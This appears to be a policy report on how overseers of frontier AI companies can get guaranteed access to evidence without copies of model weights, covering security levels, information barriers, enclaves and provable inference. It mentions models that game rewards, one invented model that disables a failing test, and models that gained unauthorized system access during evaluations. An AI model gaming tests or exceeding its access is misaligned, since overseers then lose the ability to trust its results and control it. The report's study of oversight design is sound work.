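# Giving Overseers of AI Companies Guaranteed Access Without Exposing Model Weights

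## What AI companies protect and who needs to see inside

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, restrict who can see those models and the work behind them, both for commercial reasons and because a stolen model could help someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. They also answer, to varying degrees, to people whose job is to check whether the models are safe and whether managers are making sound decisions about them. Some of these people work inside the company, while others sit on its board or work at outside testing groups or in government. The practical problem is how to show them what they need to see without giving more people access to the company's most valuable assets.

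### Weights and checkpoints

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. For the largest models, the file takes up terabytes. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months of computation until the model performs well, and the final weights encode nearly everything the model can do.

During training, the company periodically saves the weights as checkpoints, which engineers can return to if something goes wrong later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in February 2026 with a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint would also be useful to a thief. It may be even more dangerous than the finished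 model, because companies usually train a model to refuse harmful requests only late in the process.

Whoever copies the weights gets the product of all that work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, compares the cost of building a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

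The company also can't take back a leaked model. It controls its models by running them on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine, and that copy can be in a thousand places by the next day. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked. An opinion piece on security for AI research by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cites reporting that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee at one of them leaked it.

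### Secrets that are not weights

Weights are one kind of sensitive asset, meaning anything whose copying would harm the company or the public. Training methods are another, and a rival may want them more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, extends the 2024 work to techniques and know-how. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needs for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

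Source code, the programs that train and run models, can contain those methods in working form. Companies sometimes lose control of their code. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, recounts that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. Companies also protect hazardous findings, which are what testers learn when they try to get dangerous help from a model, such as a prompt that reliably defeats its safeguards. For public safety reasons, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report.

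### The usual defenses

Companies protect weights mainly by limiting who can access them. Some specialists RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to something like the low tens of people. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND recommends giving staff access through software that lets them run the model but makes copying it hard, since most work with a model does not require reading the weights file itself.

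The February report gives a fair idea of ordinary practice. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems make stealing several terabytes slow and easier to notice. Stolen passwords are meant not to work outside approved networks. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

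Training methods need a different kind of protection because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues center their scheme on compartmentalization, in which the company divides its secrets so that each person sees only what their work requires. In its mildest form, this means habitually keeping sensitive research within the relevant team. A stricter company gives each compartment a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own nondisclosure agreement, and monitors what passes between compartments. At the next level, the company also separates compartments with encryption, and at the strictest level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

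People usually compare companies' security using a five-level scale, also from RAND's 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
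| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, stricter vetting |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A first version of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was published in May 2026.

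*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3, which seems slightly too high for at least one of them. SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee, but Anthropic said in February that its protections did not cover insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. They did not cover sophisticated state attackers either. Anthropic has since tightened access. It also allows only pre-approved software on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure, so its protections are too uneven for a single level to describe them well.

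RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes "organizationally approved access", which is the kind of access an overseer has. Its SL4 measures include "preventing third-party access", and outside evaluators are third parties. Read literally, the rule against belonging to two top compartments would exclude a safety reviewer who looks across all of them. Security staff who apply such measures are doing their job, and the Mistral leak supports their case, but applied without exceptions, the measures shut out overseers.

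### Four kinds of overseer

An overseer is anyone whose job is to check the company's safety decisions. Internal safety staff test models, study how they go wrong, and recommend whether a training run should continue, stop or return to an earlier checkpoint. Directors, who supervise the company's managers, decide whether to approve plans such as using a new model in the company's own research.

Outside evaluators decide whether the company's account of its risks holds up. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, partly because a survey of model use had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Officials decide whether the government should step in. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*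 reported that Anthropic has itself proposed rules that include authority to block risky models. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident.

All four depend on decision-relevant information, meaning information that could change what they decide or recommend. Much of it concerns models the public never uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, and stresses how little outsiders know about the practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 scored well above Mythos Preview,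 62.8% against 54.8%, on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

An invented case shows how all four overseers can miss something that nobody is hiding. A company tries a new training method that rivals would want, so its security team restricts the project to thirty people. None of them is a safety researcher, because the safety team reviews models before release and nobody plans to release this one. The project lead tells the chief executive that results are promising. The board, whose quarterly papers cover products and revenue, hears of "continued research progress". The outside evaluator's contract covers models on the release schedule. The government office receives only incident reports, and there have been no incidents. In the seventh week, an engineer notices that the model has begun switching off a test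 it keeps failing. She notes this in the project's tracker, which only the thirty can open. A colleague repairs the test, and a month later the model is helping to write the training code for its successor.

Everyone in this story followed the rules. The problem is that companies normally apply need-to-know by asking who needs the information to do the project's work, which doesn't include checking the project. Adding every overseer to the compartment would be a poor remedy because it would reveal the new method to people who have no use for it. Overseers need to know that the model exists, what staff use it for, and that it disabled a test.

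### Learning a fact and obtaining a copy

Oversight and tight security are compatible only because learning a fact differs from obtaining a copy of an asset. A director who learns that a model disabled a test in week seven can act on that fact but still has no way to run the model. Someone with a copy of an asset, such as a weights file or a code repository, can use it without the company.

Using a model on the company's servers falls somewhere between the two. In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse was serious, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes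 of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody had taken any weights. Meta could not cut off use of LLaMA in this way because other people had copies of the weights.

Seeing model weights is fairly distinct from copying them, because nobody can memorize terabytes. Volkov and colleagues recommend secure rooms and stripped-down laptops for audits, which rely on the fact that a person can read far less from a screen than the weights file contains. Heavy use of a model can still come close to copying it, since RAND counts distillation, training an imitation on a model's answers, among the ways to steal a model.

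The line between seeing a secret and copying it is much weaker for training methods. Some of the most valuable methods are so compact that an overheard phone call could give them away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Anyone who understands a secret that small has in effect copied it, so restricting access to a locked room does not help. The same is true of many hazardous findings. A company can therefore more freely share facts about how a model behaves, but has more reason to withhold details of how it built the model.

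### What makes access guaranteed

Overseers sometimes see a great deal. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team all the text it had removed from the public version and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. In 2026 some outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, but the companies had invited them and could withdraw the invitations.

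Guaranteed access is access that the people under oversight cannot narrow or withdraw at will. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in an outside evaluator's environment. It then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models while it worked out safer practices, and later resumed them. The company had a good reason, but it decided by itself to stop outside testing just after its models had misbehaved, and it decided when testing could start again. Under a guarantee, the pause would have needed either someone else's agreement or an end date that the company could not move.

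Whether access is guaranteed is also separate from how broad it is. A director might have a firm right to read one list of training runs and nothing else. An evaluator might be allowed to query every model, but only for as long as the chief executive is happy with the results.

The first step in building guaranteed access is to separate the information that a decision requires from the assets that nobody should copy. Evaluators can then be given technical access to models without receiving a copy. The next step is to place overseers inside the company, settle what they may report and to whom, and guard against capture (overseers coming to serve the company) and evasion (the company complying on paper while keeping matters out of their sight). The company then needs to keep access logs that nobody can secretly alter and a read-only record of training and deployment decisions, and it must give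 notice before using a model internally. Directors need risk reports and indicators, and their own technical advisers to help interpret them. The last steps are to set terms that make access hard to withdraw and to judge what all these designs can and cannot guarantee.

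## Separating what a decision requires from what must not be copied

If a company sorts its information by starting from the decisions overseers make, it gets a short list of things to show and a reason for showing each one. If it starts from its secrets instead, it will find a reason to protect nearly every item, and overseers will get whatever is left over.

### From decisions to evidence

The first step is to list the decisions an overseer makes. In the hypothetical thirty-person project, the board must decide whether staff may use the new model to write training code for its successor.

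The next step is to list the questions whose answers could change each decision. Here the board would want to know whether the model has interfered with tests, which systems it can change, and whether anyone would notice if it deliberately wrote a flaw into the code. It would also want to know whether safety staff tested the same version that engineers will use. The list does not include how the new training method works, at least at first.

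The company then looks for the least sensitive evidence that answers each question. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide evidence into four types, which grow more sensitive in this order:

- structural: organization charts, policies and board minutes
- procedural: documents describing how controls are meant to work
- operational: interviews and incident records, which show how the controls work in practice
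- technical: logs, test data and the model itself

Documents are sometimes enough. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level, and made recommendations without using the weights.

The last step is to request more sensitive evidence, but only where the answer would otherwise be unreliable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of disclosure. For a company's own test results, the lowest level is an assertion without supporting detail, as when OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. At the middle level, the company adds its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and at the highest it hands over full reports and transcripts.

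Charnock and colleagues base the choice of level on how the company weighs accuracy against security. That lets the company being overseen choose, so it would be better to agree beforehand on what triggers a move to a higher level. An overseer might move up when a score falls close to a limit, when two pieces of evidence conflict, or when the only support for an answer is a statement by someone who benefits from it. Overseers should be especially suspicious of written procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing, where auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow them. If the company refuses to move to a higher level, Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion.

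Some overseers can do their job without seeing the sensitive evidence. An evaluator can read the transcripts and give the board a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes a sample statement in which auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. A director can act on that statement, which contains almost nothing a thief could use.

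### Ten items sorted

The table applies these steps to the board's decision about the new model. The value ratings are judgments about that decision and would differ for another decision. The harm ratings draw on Gomez and colleagues and on *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defense think tank RUSI. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access would help an attacker. They call their ratings indicative, and Google supported the study.

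| Item | Value to the decision | Harm if leaked | Safer substitute | When to ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies, board minutes on risk | High | Low | None needed | – |
| List of internal uses | High | Low to medium | Uses and permissions, with project names removed | Logs show a use missing from the list |
| Dangerous-capability results | High | Medium | Scores with sample sizes and confidence intervals | A score is close to a limit |
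| Safeguard failures | High | High | Number, severity and repair dates, without the prompts that worked | A repaired failure comes back |
| Incident records | High | Medium to high | Dated summary and an interview with those involved | Accounts conflict |
| Training compute | Medium | Low to medium | A range, or a ratio to the previous model | The ends of the range would lead to different decisions |
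| Training data | Medium | High | Excluded topics and the share of dual-use material | The model knows things the company says it filtered out |
| Reinforcement learning environments (tasks on which a model earns rewards) | High | High | Share of tasks with known loopholes; yes or no on whether any rewarded disabling a test | The model cheats outside training |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | High | Medium to high | Share that a monitor flagged, plus a random sample to view on site | The share drops without explanation |
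| Weights | Low | Very high | Signed statement that the tested and deployed files match | An independent check finds a mismatch |

Weights are the easiest item to sort because a board learns nothing by reading the file. Some tests require access to the model's internals, but evaluators can run those on the company's servers. The board does need to know whether the tested model is the one in use. Staff can check this by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of each model's weight file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and comparing the two.

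Reinforcement learning environments are much harder because they may explain why a model learned to switch off tests and may also contain some of the company's best ideas. A count of tasks with known loopholes leaves out the loopholes nobody has found. An overseer who sees the model cheating will therefore need to read some of the tasks, and should be the one to choose them.

Substitutes can also be too vague. A range is narrow enough if the board would make the same decision at either end. A yes-or-no answer leaves out the margin, so "below the limit" could mean half the limit or 99 percent of it.

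### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. A country that promises to dismantle warheads has to show that they are real without revealing how it builds them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a 1967 exercise in which teams made up almost entirely of serving US officers monitored the dismantling of 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, with four levels of access. At the lowest level, 49 percent of the inspectors' judgments were correct, about the rate expected from guessing, and the operation revealed 34 classified items. At the highest level, which included X-ray plates of the weapons, 81 percent were correct, but the operation revealed 112 classified items.

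An information barrier is meant to avoid this trade-off. In the design MacArthur describes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, the two sides first agree on a property to test and a threshold that is not secret. A detector then measures the object inside a shielded system, and a computer compares the secret reading with the threshold. Inspectors see only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency together designed one such system to check whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. A Russian institute built the system and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur, 2019, *AVNG*).

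Trials of the technique have gone fairly well. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that two jointly designed barriers worked in an exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, and deleted their data after each result. At an American demonstration for Russian visitors, described in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose which sample to measure again, and the system shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reported a barrier that rejected a depleted-uranium fake and accepted genuine items of highly enriched uranium. But practical use lags well behind these trials. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

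Much of the difficulty is trusting the device. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that someone who tampers with it could make it leak secrets to the inspectors or pass fake warheads. Neither the host nor the inspectors can rule out tampering by looking at a colored light. The 1967 trial shows that inspectors have reason to fear being deceived. When they analyzed uranium and plutonium samples in the host's laboratories, technicians secretly swapped materials or altered equipment in 187 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven. A final team of professional scientists caught none, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended using a laboratory under the inspectors' complete control.

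Both sides therefore need to examine the device. MacArthur proposes putting nothing secret in the device's design, so that everyone can inspect it, and running it on unclassified material with the readings visible. Norway and the United Kingdom used modular parts, which the host could swap out when inspectors asked to take them away and check them. The 2026 barrier uses analog electronics because nobody can yet fully inspect a modern digital chip. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns, however, that the host's own safety and secrecy check, which may happen with no inspector present, is a prime opportunity to tamper with the device.

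People can also clash over who does the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a US-UK exercise in 2010 and 2011. The monitoring team expected to authenticate equipment without explaining itself, while the host team expected an equal say. The monitors found the host's questions controlling, and the host began to doubt the monitors' sincerity.

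An AI company's fingerprint comparison is a simple information barrier because it takes two secret files and reports only whether they match. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) observes that warhead tests that compare an object with a known genuine one are only as good as the reference object. Fingerprint comparison has the same weakness, since a match is no evidence that anyone tested the model properly. If the company's own machines produce the fingerprints, the overseer also needs a reason to trust those machines.

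Barriers that test for a list of properties have a different weakness. If the list is incomplete, a fake may pass every test. This problem is worse for AI than for warheads. Physicists know how weapons-grade plutonium registers on a detector, but there is no agreed list of measurements that would identify a safe model. A barrier could reliably check whether a training run used more than a set amount of compute, but it would not have caught the model switching off a test in week seven, because nobody had thought to test for that.

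### When the evidence is itself a trade secret

If the secret training method taught the model to switch off tests, the overseers need to judge the cause and the proposed repair, and both involve the method the company most wants to protect.

Staff can still give overseers evidence of cause and effect without revealing the method. They can train two small models, one with the method and one without, and report how often each interferes with tests. They can then apply the repair and report the rate again. However, small models may not behave like large ones.

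If that leaves too much doubt, one or two people can read the method itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing such material on site to part of an audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The clean team tells the other overseers whether the explanation is sound and whether the repair addresses it. Because the other overseers must rely on the team's judgment, they should have a say in who is on it.

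### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

After the 1967 trial, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that inspectors could learn sensitive design information from tools, fixtures, handling equipment and shipping containers. Some information that would have helped a foreign government was unclassified.

AI companies face the same problem, and safer substitutes can contribute to it. Suppose a company tells an evaluator that its new model used one to two times the training compute of its last one. The evaluator also sees test scores that, going by public trends, would require eight times the last model's compute. Together, these facts show that the company has found a way to make training four to eight times as efficient, which neither fact would reveal alone. Repeated answers can also leak information. If the company first gives a range of 1 to 2 and later gives 1.8 to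 3 for the same run, the true figure must lie between 1.8 and 2.

How much a fact reveals depends on what the recipient already knows. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* therefore measures privacy by how much an inspector learns beyond their prior knowledge. An AI company can apply the same idea by keeping a register of what each overseer has received. Someone checks each new disclosure against the register and public information, and the company reports figures in fixed bands that don't overlap. The register should also cover long periods of model access, since Hurel and colleagues warn that the information an evaluator extracts can add up over time.

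Almost any fact might reveal a secret when combined with another, so a company could use this argument to withhold anything. The company should have to name the secret at risk and the facts that would together expose it, then blur whichever fact matters least to the decision. In the example, that is the compute figure. If the company gives it as a range of one to ten times, the implied efficiency gain runs from 0.8 to 8, so there may be no gain at all, and the evaluator still sees the scores.

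### Know-how that evaluators carry to a rival

A nondisclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from handing over a document, but the evaluator will still remember what they learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people use but don't write down. Hurel and colleagues call it "capability reconstruction" when someone learns enough about a company's methods and data to build a similar model. Their example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers. He was an insider, and staff who change jobs probably carry far more knowledge between AI companies than visiting evaluators do.

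The usual remedies are contract clauses against competing use and cooling-off periods that bar people from moving directly between audit roles and AI companies. Both have drawbacks, because few people can do this work and an evaluator who has seen several companies is better at spotting what is unusual in one. It makes sense to restrict people according to what they saw. Someone who saw only test results and incident summaries could start at a rival the next month, while someone who read a training method should wait until the method has lost most of its value.

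### Who decides what is secret

The most serious objection to this procedure is that its outcome depends on who applies it. If the company decides what is sensitive, it can label an embarrassing fact a trade secret and reduce oversight without breaking any rule.

Relying on the overseers to identify secrets would not work well either. In the 1967 trial, the inspectors noticed on average only 56 percent of the classified information in front of them. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission had to watch every operation to record the rest. Recognizing a secret takes expertise, and most of the expertise in AI training methods is inside the companies.

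One reply is to disclose by default. The company and its overseers agree on a short list of protected assets, and everything else is open to them. For each item it withholds, the company records a title, a date, a reason and the substitute it offers, much as lawyers in American lawsuits list the documents they hold back as privileged. Overseers can then see when a company claims secrecy heavily, though it can still stretch a category such as "training methods" to cover a great deal.

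Another option is to appoint a neutral person, whom neither side can dismiss, to do the classifying. That person would need to understand the secrets and would become one more target for thieves. Using a neutral party only for appeals exposes much less. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, with rapid resolution so that the company can't delay an audit by arguing. If a training run lasts six weeks, an appeal that takes two months has the same effect as a refusal.

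Brundage and colleagues also borrow a rule from financial auditing. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor draws an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a sign that the answer is unfavorable. The rule doesn't require anyone to force a disclosure, but it works only if the answer has consequences for the company. A company that can't use its model until the board has an answer will look hard for a safe way to give one. If the only consequence is a critical paragraph in an evaluator's report, the company may accept the criticism and still refuse access.

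None of these replies helps with an item that overseers don't know exists. For that, Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs. Sampling is good at detecting frequent withholding. If a company has wrongly withheld 5 percent of its log entries, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it has wrongly withheld one entry in a thousand, the chance is about 6 percent. The overseer has to draw the sample from the complete log, because a company that prepares the list of entries to sample from can leave some out.

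## Giving technical access without releasing a copy

Evaluators can get most of the evidence they need from the model itself while its weights stay on the company's servers. Companies can arrange this in several ways, which differ in how much of the model's internals evaluators can examine and how much the company learns about their tests.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators with black-box access send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. Evaluators might see the probability the model gave each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). They might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. With white-box access, they can read and alter all the activations and decide what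 fine-tuning should reward. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access with information from the company to define three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
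| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, its checkpoints and a version without refusal training; read its reasoning; switch off its filters | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, how safeguards perform | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model; see word probabilities and filter responses | Detailed test methods, tool settings | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; use gradients; inspect the filters directly | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of training data | Releases that depend on the results |

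Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and AL2 as the state of the art. In January 2026 they reported that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Every level gives evaluators at least 20 business days. But in 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

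This version of AL3 does not require the company to hand over weights. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but include full access to weights in AL3. A company and an evaluator should therefore agree on a list of permitted operations, because the company may take "white-box" to mean a request for the weights file when the evaluator wants only activations.

### From a type of access to a control

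Hurel and colleagues' matrix rates eight types of access against seven security risks: model theft, reconstruction of the company's methods, tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It also covers the harm someone could do with the model's capabilities. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route.

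Reading a model's internals gets a high rating for theft risk because someone who can open the weights file may be able to copy it. The matching technical controls include secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip, and computing environments that block exports. Hurel and colleagues add personnel screening, session logs, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. The matrix puts weights and activations in the same row, but if evaluators need only activations, the company can build an interface that returns them without giving evaluators access to the weights file. That removes the main reason for the high rating, though Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered parts of models from what an interface returned.

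Querying the model is rated a medium theft risk. The danger is distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. An enclave can't prevent that because the thief needs only the answers. The company has to limit the number of queries, look for suspicious patterns in them, and ban evaluators from collecting answers for training. A biology evaluation might need a few thousand answers on one subject, so a request for millions across every subject would stand out. But a company that reviews queries also sees the evaluator's test questions, and could train its next model to pass the test.

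### Five ways to keep the weights in place

| Method | What it hides, and from whom | What the company can still see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query interface | Weights, from the evaluator | Every prompt and answer | Staff time to build and monitor it |
| Controlled room | Weights and documents, from everyone outside | Everything done on its machines | Travel, vetting and escorts |
| Code sent to the model | Weights and raw data, from the evaluator | The evaluator's code | Staff time to review every program |
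| Secure enclave | Weights, from the evaluator; test questions, from the company | The agreed code | Special chips and much engineering |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights, from anyone who checks the proof | Prompts and answers | Roughly 70 to 95 times the computing time |

A query interface is the cheapest option because companies already run one for customers. They can extend it to return word probabilities or activations, and give evaluators accounts that expire automatically. Its main weakness for an overseer is that the evaluator cannot directly check which model is answering.

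A controlled room suits material that is too sensitive to send over a network, such as source code or full incident files. The evaluator works on a company-owned machine that can reach the agreed files and the model but has no wireless connection or working USB ports. Someone from the company checks any notes before the evaluator takes them out. The company also decides what the machine can do, so an evaluator on site may still have little access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, in which three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

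Evaluators can also send in code for the company to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at the video platform Dailymotion, which used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion put its recommendation data on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code on. The researchers, who never saw the real data, then submitted the code with an explanation of what it would measure. Dailymotion approved the code, ran it on the real data and returned the result, which was that its algorithm did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos.

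The same procedure would work for a model's internals. An evaluator could develop a program using an open model, then ask the company to run it on its closed model and return one score for each of 10,000 prompts. The company has to check that the program doesn't hide other information in the scores, which is easier when the output is small. But the company reads the code and so learns what the evaluator suspects. In OpenMined's trials, the owner of the data or model could also refuse any question.

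#### Secure enclaves

An enclave can let an AI company and its overseer each keep information hidden from the other. It encrypts its memory so that even the people running the machine cannot read it, and it produces a signed certificate showing which program it ran.

Beers and Toner describe a trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on the model. Both approved the code, then loaded everything into an enclave that ran only that code. The design kept the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, though Anthropic could read the code. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

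The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset, so neither side had real secrets to protect. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved and only engineering remains, though they expect a lot of it for the largest models. GPT-2 fits on one chip, but a frontier model runs across many, so the protection has to cover every chip and the connections between them.

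Enclaves also require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that someone might steal the manufacturer's master keys, find a flaw in the chip's built-in software, or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The technique works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids relying on any single digital component. Its auditing environment repeats computations and cross-checks the results under physical monitoring, and releases only a disclosure in a format both sides have agreed on.

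#### Proving which model answered

None of this helps if the company uses a different model from the one it shows evaluators. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research group FAR.AI, notes that modifying a model may invalidate its evaluation results. The fingerprint comparison in the previous section shows that two files match. A cryptographic proof goes further by showing that a particular file produced a particular answer.

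Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for proving which weights produced a model's answer. The company running the model first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes which weights it is using without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the company's computers also generate a proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help with internal security and with verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

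Proofs used to be impractical for models this large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that earlier systems took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Song gives 71 to 93 times, relative to the time an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, calls this "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

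An overseer could reduce the computation needed for proofs by choosing a random sample of answers for the company to prove. If proving an answer takes 80 times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in a thousand increases computation by about 8 percent.

A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves a whole-number approximation of the calculation that servers normally run, and the results sometimes differ. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, only about 3 percent of 50-token answers would match throughout. Unless a company served the whole-number version to its users, it would often be unable to prove an honest answer.

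Song's alternative leaves the normal servers unchanged and checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. Its default settings would catch a company that swapped in a cheaper model for a whole response. But they would also accept a response if just under half the computation was wrong, or if just under half the tokens broke the model's rule for choosing them. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Customers who worry about getting a cheaper model than they paid for may accept the default. But changing one sentence can turn an alarming answer into a reassuring one, so the default is much too loose for an overseer.

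Even a perfect proof covers only the answers someone asks about. It cannot show that the company has no other model running elsewhere.

### What an outbound data limit stops

Whichever method a company uses, it can also cap how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights. If a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is about 1 TB. Copying it would take 11.6 days under a cap of 1 MB per second, and 1,000 days under a cap of 1 GB per day.

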